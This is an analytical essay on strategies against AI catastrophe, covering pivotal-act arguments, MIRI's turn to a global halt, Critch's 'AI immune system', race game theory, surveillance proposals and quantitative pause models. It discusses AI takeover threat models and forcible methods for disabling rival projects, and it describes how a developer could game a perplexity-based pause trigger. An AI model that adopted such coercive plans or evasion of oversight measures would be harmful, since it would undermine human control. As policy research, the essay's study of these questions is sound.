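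Premise 5 may well be true, since anything able to overpower every developer could presumably do a lot of damage. But an AI doesn't have to be harmless to be safe. People run nuclear reactors, which are potentially very dangerous, by maintaining the conditions that keep them under control. Yudkowsky used the same comparison for a powerful AI. He said he would accept a system that could perform a pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of killing over a billion people, but he didn't think anyone was on course to build even that. The argument therefore needs a further premise, that people will not learn to control dangerous AI before someone loses control of it. Whether that is true depends on how hard alignment is, which is already widely disputed and can't be settled by showing that weak systems are limited.

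Premise 5 also assumes that a single AI does all the work. Christiano expects early advanced systems to carry out large technical projects by combining abilities they learned on smaller tasks, with many humans involved at first. No single part of such a project would need to be able to stop everyone. Yudkowsky could fairly reply that the danger would then come from the combination, but people would have more places to check the work.

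An AI might also help people solve alignment without stopping anybody. Ngo was most interested in this option. Yudkowsky thought it worse than having an AI invent a decisive technology, because an AI that solved alignment would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. Christiano replied that AI systems will be able to suggest and criticise research ideas well before they can double the pace of AI research. By the time they can double it, he expects them to speed up alignment research greatly as well, though he does not claim that this makes the problem go away.

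They disagree about whether humans could tell good alignment research from bad. Christiano says that in almost every field of research, checking an answer is much easier than finding it. Alignment may be an exception because, as he says elsewhere in the reply, companies can probably build valuable products without solving it, so a mistaken solution may not visibly fail until it is too late.

Premise 5 is compatible with an AI that is very good at mathematics. Yudkowsky told Ngo in 2021 that an AI with a vast store of fairly shallow mathematical patterns might prove a theorem slightly beyond human reach, such as the ABC conjecture, without becoming dangerous. Claude has since proved the Riemann hypothesis, but only a similarly limited AI that could do something about other people's AI projects would be evidence against the premise.

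### MIRI's change of strategy

By the start of 2024 MIRI had stopped relying on a technical solution. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, gave the reasons in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024). Because a worldwide halt was so obviously difficult, MIRI had until recently placed much more hope in using aligned AI to stop the spread of dangerous AI. It had since become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and had found the public and policymakers more receptive than it expected. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs in *TIME*, and his article was the most visited page on the magazine's website for a week. Later that year Chuck Schumer opened a forum at the US Senate by asking attendees how likely they thought AI was to lead to doomsday. This receptiveness came about without superhuman manipulation, which is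 a further reason to doubt Yudkowsky's reply to Ngo about persuasion.

MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) described the new aim as intergovernmental agreements to stop frontier development "for a very long time". The next month Duleba (2024), in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, wrote that MIRI wanted the major powers to shut down frontier development worldwide, and that "nothing less than this" would prevent misaligned AI from destroying humanity. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, set out the research questions that such a policy raises and considered four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the paper, they found only one without an unacceptable risk of catastrophe, in which humanity builds the ability to monitor and restrict AI development and then probably uses it for a long halt. MIRI's work changed accordingly.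 *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* told donors that their money had once funded alignment publications and had more recently funded governance research and a book. MIRI's draft treaty also dates from 2025.

MIRI gave up premise 4. In 2022 Yudkowsky had argued that people can't simply decide not to build advanced AI, because restraint by the leading developers only delays the danger. The one exception he allowed was a complete worldwide halt to progress in both hardware and software. MIRI now campaigns for something close to that. Bourgon wrote that policy efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to work. According to a dissenting note in the same post, influencing AI companies looked more promising than regulation over the next one to three years.

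MIRI kept the first three premises, which is why Duleba could still insist on nothing less than a worldwide shutdown. It did not retract premise 5, but its plan no longer depends on that premise. Yudkowsky and Soares have become more doubtful about technical work. Both think humanity should find ways to make people smarter before it attempts alignment. A halt would have to last long enough for that.

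Bourgon also described a fallback in case governments refuse a moratorium. They could build an "off switch", the legal and technical capability to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, if they later decide they must. An off switch stops nobody until someone uses it, so until then it is a partial measure. MIRI can support building one without contradicting premises 1 to 3, which rule out relying on a weak measure alone but leave open whether a weak measure can make a strong one easier to adopt.

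## One actor with overwhelming power, or many acting together

MIRI once put its hopes in a single team with a powerful AI, and now puts them in governments. The AI researcher Andrew Critch argued for a similar shift in two posts in 2022. He agreed that humanity is on a dangerous path and needs a large change of direction, but he opposed relying on one company, person or AI system to bring about the whole change.

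### The harm done by planning to use force

In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, Critch describes ways a developer might forcibly shut down its rivals, such as hacking into their computers to destroy their data, sending tiny robots to wreck their chips, and flooding the media with machine-written campaigns until the law closes the rivals down. He thinks such a plan does harm long before anyone carries it out.

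Rivals will probably hear of a developer's plan to gain overwhelming power, if only from employees who leave. They then have reason to fear for their property and even their physical safety, and to try to finish first, which leads them to take more risks. The developer also has to hire people who will tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world, and Critch expects them to trust one another less as the team grows. If the team does build something powerful, its members will feel pressure to use it before anyone can stop them, just when they most need time to check that it is safe.

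These are predictions about how people behave, and Critch had no record of a leading company trying the plan. He was relieved that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to believe in it. Companies also have many other reasons to race, so one more may not change much.

Critch had, however, met at least a dozen people who seriously favoured the plan. Like Yudkowsky, they expected that someone would eventually build an unsafe AI unless every other project stopped, so they thought the first group to build a safe one should use it to destroy the others' hardware. Critch accepts the premise but says the conclusion doesn't follow, because the group doesn't have to act alone. Before its AI is that powerful, the AI will probably have other surprising abilities. The group can show these to influential outsiders who had doubted they were possible, and the outsiders can help to regulate everyone.

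One commenter replied that the people Critch criticises are much more pessimistic about persuading global institutions, and aren't committing a fallacy. The commenter wrote that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan", and that telling these people this is the United Nations' job doesn't help if they can't make the United Nations care.

Critch shows that force is not the only option, but not that the alternative is more likely to work. Governments have known for years that experiments which make viruses more dangerous could start a pandemic, yet they have not agreed on a worldwide ban. AI is worth far more money, which makes a ban harder, though governments may act faster against something that could overthrow them. MIRI later found policymakers more receptive than it had expected, which is some evidence for Critch, but receptive policymakers may still not enact a ban.

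Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to forcibly destroy hardware in an emergency, for example if an AI has leaked onto the internet or an irresponsible country is building one unsafely. But he doesn't want AI companies to do the planning.

### The AI immune system

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch distinguishes a pivotal outcome, a change that puts humanity on a safer course, from a pivotal process, in which many institutions each help bring about that change.

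His example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet, including satellites and household devices, would become much more secure, and a network of emitters could disable any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI agents. The emitters would use an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that damages electronics. If one institution imposed this system on the world, that would be a pivotal act. In a pivotal process, one company might design the emitters, another build them, and several states install them on their own territory.

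Critch claims that it is safer and more practical for many actors to share the work than for one to do it all, because the world then changes one piece at a time and no single lab alarms everyone by preparing to act alone. He asks readers to assume that the finished system would make the world safe, and he doesn't predict that humanity will manage to coordinate.

Yudkowsky answered by asking who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would inflict on countries that refused. He also asked how anyone could be sure that the resulting world dictatorship would stay friendly to its citizens. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how scary these things are, because "it's easy for things to sound less scary when they're vague".

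Other commenters tried to supply the missing details. One, who had spent a career on hardware and software systems, thought such a pulse emitter would in practice be a missile with a small warhead. A false alarm would then mean firing a missile at an innocent target, possibly across a border if the suspected AI were in China or Russia.

The same commenter sketched a monitoring system that would be hard to hack. Many computers would inspect internet traffic and send alerts in a fixed format to a central machine, and a person would review each alert before anyone acted. The commenter thought hackers could do little beyond causing a false alarm or suppressing a real one. The bigger problem was that nobody knows what evidence of a rogue AI looks like, so the system could miss one even if nobody hacked it.

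A second commenter argued that an imprecise detector will either shut down nearly everything or miss a rogue AI. A precise detector would probably need constant updates as AI changes, and each update would give an attacker another way in. The only alternative the commenter saw was for the designers to get a very difficult task right once and never have to correct it.

The immune system looks much more frightening in detail than in Critch's outline, as Yudkowsky expected. Part of the difficulty disappears if every country agrees to act only on its own territory, because then no missile has to cross a border. But if one country with large data centres refuses, the others must either leave a gap or overrule it, and dividing up the construction doesn't settle who has the authority to overrule it.

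Involving more people can also cause harmful delay. Another commenter distinguished a plan that is unlikely to cause a disaster from one that is unlikely to be followed by a disaster. Early in the COVID pandemic, the US drug regulator blocked tests it had not approved. This reduced the harm bad tests could do, but the lack of testing did much more harm. Similarly, a process with many committees might never hurt anyone and still finish after a careless company had built a superintelligence. How much the delay matters depends on how soon the danger arrives.

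### Technical and political ability

A commenter on Critch's first post suggested treating the choice as a matter of degree. Someone who could build an aligned AI of unlimited power in a basement would need no political support, and a leader whom the whole world obeyed would need no advanced technology. Neither case is realistic, so any workable plan needs some technology and some political support, and the less it has of one, the more it needs of the other. Critch liked the idea and added that technical ability does more to help someone act alone, while political ability does more to help people act together without violating one another's boundaries.

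In the immune system, if every government cooperates, officials can inspect data centres and switch off their power without new technology. If a small country refuses, the others may be able to cut off its supply of chips. If a great power refuses, the others would need a way to disable its well-defended computers, and that may take an AI nobody knows how to build safely.

The same commenter argued that an AI should be as weak as it can be while still doing its job, just as a phone app should have as few permissions as possible, because weaker systems are easier to align and test. Political support therefore makes the technical problem easier. Yudkowsky's premise is that no AI able to stop every rival is safe merely because it is weak. That is most plausible when the AI has to overcome everyone's resistance, and less plausible when it only has to help willing governments find a few cheats.

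The two abilities can also work against each other. A company that builds powerful weapons to need less cooperation will probably get less of it, for the reasons Critch gives. A shock can change politicians' priorities, though it doesn't make them any wiser, and it helps only people who have prepared for it. The commenter thought anyone who already had vaccine factories, trial designs and contacts at the regulator when COVID struck would have won approval much faster.

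### A race between two developers

The EA Forum post *Claim* uses a small game to show how a credible plan to disable rivals could cause a race. Two equally capable developers each decide whether to rush or wait. Rushing may produce a safe AI or a catastrophe that destroys both. The post compares a world where the first safe AI can stop every other project with one where it can't.

These payoffs are illustrative. If both sides wait, each gets 0, and a catastrophe gives each −100. A side gets 30 for building the first safe AI and 10 from a rival's safe AI. Each rushed AI has a 25% chance of causing a catastrophe.

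| What the developers do | A's expected payoff if the first safe AI can stop the rival | A's expected payoff if it can't |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both wait | 0 | 0 |
| A rushes, B waits | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| A waits, B rushes | −17.5 | −17.5 |
| Both rush | −10 | −32.5 |

Only the last row differs. When both rush and the winner can stop the loser, the world runs the 25% risk once. Each side has an even chance of winning, so a good result is worth 20 on average, and the expected payoff is 0.75 × 20 − 0.25 × 100 = −10. When the winner can't stop the loser, both AIs get built and both have to be safe. The chance that both are safe is 56.25%, so the expected payoff falls to −32.5.

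If the winner can't stop the loser, each side does better by waiting, whatever the other does. If the winner can stop the loser, A should still wait if B waits, but should rush if B rushes, because rushing then gives A −10 and waiting gives −17.5. Both rushing and both waiting are then equilibria, meaning that neither side gains by changing its choice alone, but A should wait only if it is at least 75% confident that B will wait.

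The plan to disable rivals makes a race less deadly, which is the main argument for the plan, but a less deadly race is also more attractive to join. In this example, racing is still worse for both sides than waiting.

The result depends on the numbers. If the risk were 20%, rushing alone would be worth 4 in either column. With a credible plan to disable rivals, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, because each side would rush whatever the other did. At 25%, the game with the plan is a stag hunt, in which both sides will cooperate if each trusts the other to. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* makes the same point more generally. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt at a risk of 10%. Above that, the hard part is assuring each side that the other will keep its word.

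Fear can also cause a race even if neither side plans to disable the other. Suppose each side expects the other's victory to be worth −50 rather than 10, because the winner might conquer it. Waiting while the rival rushes is then worth −62.5, and rushing too is worth about −49 even if both AIs get built. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that fear of a winner's decisive advantage could drive otherwise responsible developers to cut corners. A public plan to shut rivals down by force would give them good reason to fear this.

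Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a worse catastrophe would not make the two sides more careful, because a loss that falls equally on both cancels out when each compares its options. If the catastrophe in the table were worth −1,000, rushing against a rival who rushes would be worth −235 and waiting −242.5, so rushing would still be better by 7.5, as before. But this holds only if the rival is going to rush anyway. If the rival might wait, the worse catastrophe means that A needs to be only about 3% confident that B will wait, instead of 75%, for waiting to be the better choice. Tan's pessimism comes largely from assuming that the race is already under way and that the opponent will accelerate by default.

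Tan suggests penalizing unsafe developers heavily or making the winner share the prize. In the table, if each side received 20 from any safe AI, whoever built it, neither would gain by rushing when the other rushes. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues reach a related result with a model of two states in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026). The smaller the winner's advantage, the less the two states need to fear losing control of AI for a joint pause to be stable. In one case in their model, the leader pauses and the state behind it races to overtake, so a leader's good intentions may not be enough.

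In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two companies compete for profit and choose how fast to develop AI. When they are equally advanced, both pause just above the point where AI becomes unsafe, but they race if they are already well beyond it. A company can pause alone without losing too much because its rival also wants to avoid disaster.

These models mostly assume that a developer can rely on winning once its AI is safe, but rivals might steal the AI or sabotage the project first. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that a leader would probably need rapid recursive self-improvement to gain overwhelming power, and that this would make losing control more likely. A leader who believes this would find racing less attractive.

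### The vulnerable world hypothesis

If nobody can trust anyone else to wait, a stronger authority could make everyone wait. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives the best-known argument for such an authority. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and couldn't put one back if it did.

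He imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Governments could not have kept this secret for long or removed all the glass and metal from the world, and a few hundred destructive people would have been enough to ruin hundreds of cities. Real nuclear weapons need materials that are very hard to make, but nobody knew that in advance.

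Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, the world can't reliably solve its gravest problems of cooperation, and people have a wide range of motives. Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a halving of the world economy for more than a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

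If nuclear bombs were easy to make, almost anyone could cause a catastrophe, so states would have to watch everyone. Bostrom describes a system in which people wear cameras and microphones around their necks, and calculates that at $140 a person per year it would cost less than 1% of the world's output. Other dangers come from a few powerful actors with strong incentives to take risks. Bostrom includes a race to superintelligence among these, because a leading developer may have to choose between launching its AI before it is safe and losing its lead to someone more reckless. The world needs an institution that can make states and large companies cooperate, because watching citizens does little to prevent such a race.

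AI could move from the second group to the first if better algorithms let people build dangerous systems on home computers. An authority that had to control only a few companies and their governments would then have to control everybody. This is a reason to act while there are few developers, and also to worry about what an authority created for a few companies might become.

Under Bostrom's hypothesis, a superpower strong enough to impose safety on everyone else in an emergency would be enough, even without a world government. He also thinks this authority may have to exist before the danger is obvious, since countries can take decades to agree and might have only days to respond to a new technology.

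Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable, and he warns of the harm that relying too much on governance could do. If he is right, people could give up a great deal of freedom to prevent a disaster that was unlikely anyway.

### The danger of concentrated power

An authority that can stop every dangerous AI project can probably stop many other things, including attempts to replace it. Bostrom acknowledges that mass surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a harmful ideology or interest group might never allow the experiments that would show people a better way to live. A permanent dictatorship is less bad than extinction, but it could be just as hard to reverse.

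Keeping the system in reserve doesn't remove the danger. Bostrom calls such a system "turnkey totalitarianism", because someone could activate it later. He replies that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic, and that designers could require permission from several independent parties before the system operates. He reaches no overall verdict on whether the protection is worth the risk. But he suggests starting with partial measures in the areas that look most dangerous, while remembering that they cover only some of the possible disasters and may not last.

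Requiring permission from several parties is also the best way to make Critch's pivotal process more than a division of labour. The rule for giving permission matters a great deal. Suppose five governments can each order the destruction of AI hardware, and each has an independent 10% chance of giving the order by mistake. If any one can act alone, the chance of a mistaken attack is 41%. Bostrom and others call this problem the unilateralist's curse, and it applies equally to five AI companies each considering a pivotal act.

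Requiring all five governments to agree almost eliminates mistaken attacks, but it makes a necessary shutdown easier to block. If each government has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing in a real emergency, there is a 41% chance that at least one of them blocks the shutdown. With a majority rule, the chance of either mistake is below 1%. That is a strong argument for shared control, provided that the governments judge independently. If all five rely on the same detector, or on advice from the same AI, they may all be wrong together.

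## Whether risk falls gradually or only past a threshold

An authority able to stop every AI project would itself be dangerous, and the case for creating one is weaker if smaller measures each remove some of the risk. Whether they do depends partly on facts about AI and partly on how probabilities combine. Several people have built simple models of this, but the numbers in them are only illustrative because nobody has measured the quantities involved.

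### A race between danger and a solution

Suppose each year there is a chance *h* that someone builds an AI that causes a catastrophe, and a chance *g* that researchers solve the problem for good. If the two rates never change, catastrophe comes first with probability *h*/(*h* + *g*).

| Change | *h* | *g* | Chance that catastrophe comes first |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 4% | 1% | 80% |
| Halve both | 2% | 0.5% | 80% |
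| Halve *h* only | 2% | 1% | 67% |
| Halve *h* and double *g* | 2% | 2% | 50% |

Halving both rates doubles the average wait from 20 years to 40, which matters a great deal to the people alive during it, but a bad outcome remains just as likely. A delay lowers the eventual risk only if it slows the danger more than the solution. The same is true of Arbital's card game, where dealing more slowly doesn't change the mix of aces.

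If safety researchers need advanced models to study and to help with the work, a slowdown could easily halve the rate of safety progress, *g*, along with the rate of capabilities progress. If alignment is mostly theory that people could do today, a slowdown would not change *g*, and the risk would fall. People who disagree about whether slowing down helps may therefore be disagreeing about how alignment research works.

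A complete worldwide halt sets *h* to zero while it lasts. If it lasts ten years and *g* stays at 1%, researchers have about a 10% chance of finishing before it ends, and the risk falls from 80% to 72%. If governments also raised *g* to 5% for the decade, the risk would fall to 49%, assuming both rates then returned to their old values. So in this model even a ten-year halt can be a partial measure, and each extra year lowers the risk a little further.

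Constant rates imply that researchers are no closer to a solution in the ninth year than in the first. If alignment instead takes a fixed number of years, as in the earlier example of a ten-year treaty, a halt has to last at least that long to work, but nobody knows where that threshold is. If the work is equally likely to take any number of years from 1 to 40, each year of halt adds 2.5 percentage points to the chance of success. For anyone who has to decide now, the risk therefore falls gradually, despite the threshold. Someone who is nearly sure that the work will take more than thirty years would expect the first five years of a halt to reduce the risk very little. Yudkowsky, who wants humanity to make people smarter before it attempts alignment, is closer to that position.

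### From 75% to 40%

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, worked through a more detailed example in *How to pace the US frontier*. The example covers the period between an AI that fully automates coding and one that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover. Under the group's preferred regulation, independent assessors estimate how much risk each company is running, and the government limits that risk. This reduces the chance of takeover to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. The group chose these numbers as illustrations and is highly uncertain about them.

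The group writes that with three frontier companies, a 40% risk means an average of roughly 1% per company per month. Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months. At 1% each, the chance of getting through all of them is 0.99^54, or 58%, so the risk is 42%, close to the stated 40%. The full-speed risk of 75% corresponds to about 2.5% per company per month.

This check works only if regulation doesn't change how long the period lasts, but the regulation is supposed to lengthen it. If the period grew by a year, there would be 90 company-months, and a 1% risk in each would make the total risk 60%. To keep the total at 40%, regulators would have to hold the average to about 0.57%. A monthly limit doesn't cap the total risk, and a company that moves slowly while staying just under the limit may be more dangerous overall than one that moves faster.

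The AI Futures Project calls its own risk threshold enormously high, noting that the US aviation regulator allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. But it also thinks that keeping the risk to even 1% a month might be extremely difficult when AI is changing so fast.

Cutting the risk of takeover from 75% to 40% would more than double humanity's chance of avoiding it, from 25% to 60%. That is a very large benefit for a regulation that stops no company permanently. Whether it "drastically improves" the odds is a matter of judgment. A person could reasonably call the regulation decisive, even though the remaining 40% risk would be intolerable in any other industry.

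### When extra time helps

The economist Li Gan, who has built several models on the AI Futures Project's numbers, separates two sources of danger in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). The first is the use of an AI model of a given ability, which becomes more dangerous the longer it continues. The second is the step up to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, which is more dangerous the larger the step. Slower development prolongs the first danger without reducing the second, so a delay makes catastrophe more likely if safety researchers learn nothing in the extra time.

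In Gan's main example, a month of ordinary safety research removes about 8% of all later danger, which is quite fast progress. A month's pause at the start then prevents about fifty times as much danger as it adds, because nearly all the danger is still ahead and the current model is fairly harmless. By month 16 of the 18, the same pause adds more danger than it prevents, because the models in use are already very dangerous and little of the period is left. This result depends on assuming that the danger ends once the final AI arrives, perhaps because an AI still under control can then help to align its successors. It also depends on the 8% figure, which Gan fitted to the AI Futures Project's judgments, and nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes.

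Gan finds a threshold in what a government can promise. Suppose it promises that the danger will never exceed about 1.6% per company per month and that no advance will arrive more than a year late. Keeping both promises would require safety research to make the final model 57 times less dangerous than it would be without that research. If the research is less than about three-fifths as productive as in the main example, the government can't keep both promises under any rule. But it could still lower the risk considerably, because whatever researchers learn removes a share of the later danger.

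*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) calculates when humanity should deploy a superintelligence that might destroy it but would otherwise protect it from dangers such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. In this model, waiting makes deployment safer but exposes humanity to the other dangers for longer. If the danger of deployment shrinks at a steady rate, humanity should deploy when that danger has fallen to *b*/(*b* + *s*), where *b* is the yearly background risk of extinction and *s* is the yearly rate of safety progress. The formula has the same form as *h*/(*h* + *g*). If *b* is 0.1% and *s* is 10%, humanity should wait until the danger is about 1%.

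A government that fears destruction in a war may use a higher figure for *b*, because it cares most about its own survival. If *b* is 1% a year, then under the formula it should deploy once the danger falls to 9%. Binder points out that a partial measure such as publishing a safety technique can increase the total risk if it makes deployment safe enough to tempt such a government but not yet safe enough for humanity as a whole. The model doesn't include an estimate of how often this would happen, but it implies that making each system safer doesn't necessarily reduce the total risk.

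Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only the interests of people who are already alive, about 170,000 of whom die every day. He assumes that superintelligence could cure ageing, so delaying it also leads to deaths. The best waiting times in his model are mostly short, often a few years at most. They are longest when safety research makes moderate to slow progress, because very fast research soon makes further waiting unnecessary and very slow research makes waiting of little use. The exception is a very high initial risk with almost no safety progress, when his model recommends never launching. Anyone who also counts the future generations that extinction would prevent should be willing to wait longer, but should still agree with Bostrom that the value of a delay depends on what safety researchers achieve during it.

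### One developer outside the rule

Most real rules don't cover every developer. If ten developers are equally likely to cause a catastrophe, each contributes 0.4 percentage points of the 4% yearly danger. A rule that completely stops nine of them cuts *h* to 0.4%, and with *g* at 1%, the risk falls from 80% to 29%.

Now suppose that the tenth developer is three years behind the others and will certainly build a dangerous AI when it catches up. The rule delays dangerous AI by three years, during which researchers have a 3% chance of finding a solution, so the risk is 97% even though the rule binds nine developers out of ten. In this weakest-link case, the rule's value depends on how far behind the last developer is and how much others can do before it catches up.

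The AI Futures Project estimates that American companies are four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the American companies halted. A halt would slow China too, because Chinese companies make much of their progress by training their models on the outputs of American ones, known as distillation, and by using algorithms discovered in America. Even so, the group thinks that American rules alone could gain a year or so at most, while an international agreement could gain years and possibly decades.

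In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three companies that race for a commercial prize and share the risk of catastrophe. Each would lose everything in a catastrophe, but each bears only part of the danger its own speed creates. When all three race, the risk is 75%. If one company cuts its research on more capable models to almost nothing, the other two slow down somewhat, and the risk falls to 57%. If a rule makes all three do the same, the risk falls to 6%, and the timeline lengthens from 18 months to nearly six years.

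The lone company gives up its lead and achieves only 27% of what the common rule achieves, though that is not far below the third that might be expected from one company in three. By Gan's formula, if a rule bound two companies while the third kept its original speed, the risk would be about 39%, roughly halfway between the risk with no rule and with a complete one. Risk falls fairly evenly in this model because each company adds its own limited share of danger. The weakest-link case assumes the opposite, that any one company is enough to make catastrophe nearly certain.

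Which assumption is better depends largely on what happens after somebody succeeds. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers a leading country and a follower that is six months behind and does safety research half as fast. If both race, the chance of catastrophe is 80%. If both pause for two years and continue their safety research, it falls to 7% if the first country to finish can end the danger for everyone, for example by using its AI to defend the world. The same pause leaves the risk at 79% if the follower carries on until it has finished too.

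The 7% depends on a decisive event at the end of the pause, when the first country to finish safely begins protecting the whole world. The pause only makes it more likely that the country gets that far safely. This supports Yudkowsky's view that a delay needs a plan for what comes after it, but it also shows that a partial measure can be extremely valuable as part of such a plan. Anyone who thinks that no finishing country could or should protect the whole world needs another way to deal with the follower.

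### Equal steps from unequal positions

Yudkowsky himself proposed a way of valuing small contributions in a 2022 post that was otherwise close to despair. According to *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, he thought that humanity is very likely doomed and that we should maximise the log odds of its survival. That summary accepts the goal for the sake of argument but calls talk of dying with dignity demotivating.

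Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and log odds are the logarithm of that ratio. Adding one to the natural log odds always multiplies the odds by about 2.7, but the effect on the chance of success depends heavily on the starting point. If humanity has a 1.8% chance of survival, adding one to the log odds raises it to 4.7%. If the chance is 50%, the same change raises it to 73%, a gain about eight times as large. A graph of the chance of success against the log odds is S-shaped, nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle.

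This explains some of the disagreement about partial measures. Christiano puts the chance of takeover near 50% if development continues at full speed, which is on the steep part of the curve. Yudkowsky's estimate is far down the flat part. Even if they agreed exactly on how much a law would improve the odds, Christiano would think it very important and Yudkowsky would think it hardly worth the trouble.

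Small measures can still add up, even for someone who thinks survival is unlikely. For example, four successive steps could raise the chance of survival from 1.8% to 4.7%, 12%, 27% and then 50%. The first step adds about three percentage points and the fourth adds 23, but the fourth would have added less without the first three. Yudkowsky accepted in principle that enough contributions of this kind could save humanity, though he told people not to get their hopes up. If progress is counted this way, he has no reason to reject a modest law merely because it would leave humanity in a terrible position.

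The same curve gives pessimists some reason to prefer drastic plans, even if those plans are no better on average in log odds. Suppose one plan reliably gains one step, while another has an even chance of gaining two steps or none. From a 1.8% chance of survival, the reliable plan leads to 4.7% and the gamble to 6.9% on average. From 50%, the reliable plan leads to 73% and the gamble to 69%. The argument holds only if a failed gamble does no damage, and Yudkowsky warned in the same post that desperate schemes usually do harm.

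Log odds put very different measures on one scale. The AI Futures Project's regulation, which raises the chance of success from 25% to 60%, is worth one and a half steps. Arbital's example of a pivotal change, from 10% to 90%, is worth more than four. But the same law may not be worth the same number of steps in every situation. If the risk is 98% because no regulator can reach a careless developer, a law that is worth one and a half steps elsewhere may be worth none. Steps also don't simply add up when several measures restrain the same companies and all miss the same one.

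### Making catastrophe less likely after dangerous AI arrives

All these models concentrate on the speed of AI development and of alignment research. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, think this leaves out much of what will determine the outcome. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but they still hold Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier view that people and organisations will adapt slowly. For example, an AI may design a drug quickly, but clinical trials still take years. They complain that some of the industry's strongest critics share its belief that superintelligence will overcome such obstacles, and so treat slowing AI as the main way to keep people safe.

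They accept that slowing down can provide valuable time. But they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want a broad set of defences, of which alignment is only one. They call resilience, or society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence.

Their view fits the gradual model best. If AI causes harm through many separate failures and misuses as people adopt it, each defence prevents some of them or makes them less severe, and society can learn from those that still happen. The first model can include resilience as the chance that a dangerous AI fails to cause a catastrophe. If preparation stops half of such systems from causing one, the yearly rate of catastrophe drops from 4% to 2%, and the overall risk from 80% to 67%. Preparation would then reduce risk as much as halving the rate at which people build these systems, without needing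 the builders' agreement.

Resilience therefore avoids much of the weakest-link problem, since good defences also work against a developer that hasn't signed any agreement. But how well they work depends on how capable the AI is. Better computer security and faster vaccine production would help against a criminal with a capable model, and perhaps against an AI about as able as its human opponents. If a superintelligence could find a way past every defence, the chance of stopping it might be close to zero however well people had prepared, and the risk would return to 80%.

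Kapoor and colleagues have some evidence that such a system is not imminent. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test regularly with better models. This is sensible, because their case for relying on resilience would be much weaker if the agents began to pass.

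## Pauses and slowdowns

Defences like these are for cases where efforts to slow or stop AI development have failed. Much of the debate about such efforts began with an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. The signatories asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. Yudkowsky did not, because he thought the signatories were asking for too little.

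No lab paused or was forced to by a government. Musk announced his own AI company that July. In September Anthropic published an early example of the kind of policy the industry came to prefer, under which a company continues developing AI but promises to hold back if a model becomes too dangerous for its safeguards.

### Four kinds of pause

An unconditional pause stops every company it covers from improving its most capable models for a time, whatever those models can do. The 2023 signatories wanted one, and in August 2026 the AI Futures Project suggested another as a stopgap for the United States while officials prepared something better. It thought the government could impose this pause with almost no preparation. Nobody has to judge how dangerous a particular model is, so companies have less to argue about. But the pause also stops developers whose next model would have been harmless.

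A triggered pause starts only when a model reaches a dangerous ability, or when its developer can't show that it is safe. Amodei favours this kind and wants to slow AI by "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security have improved to match, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested a trigger that relies partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Companies would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea but point out that a company could cheat. For example, a very capable model that never used the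 letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it would give zero probability to every word containing one. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one.

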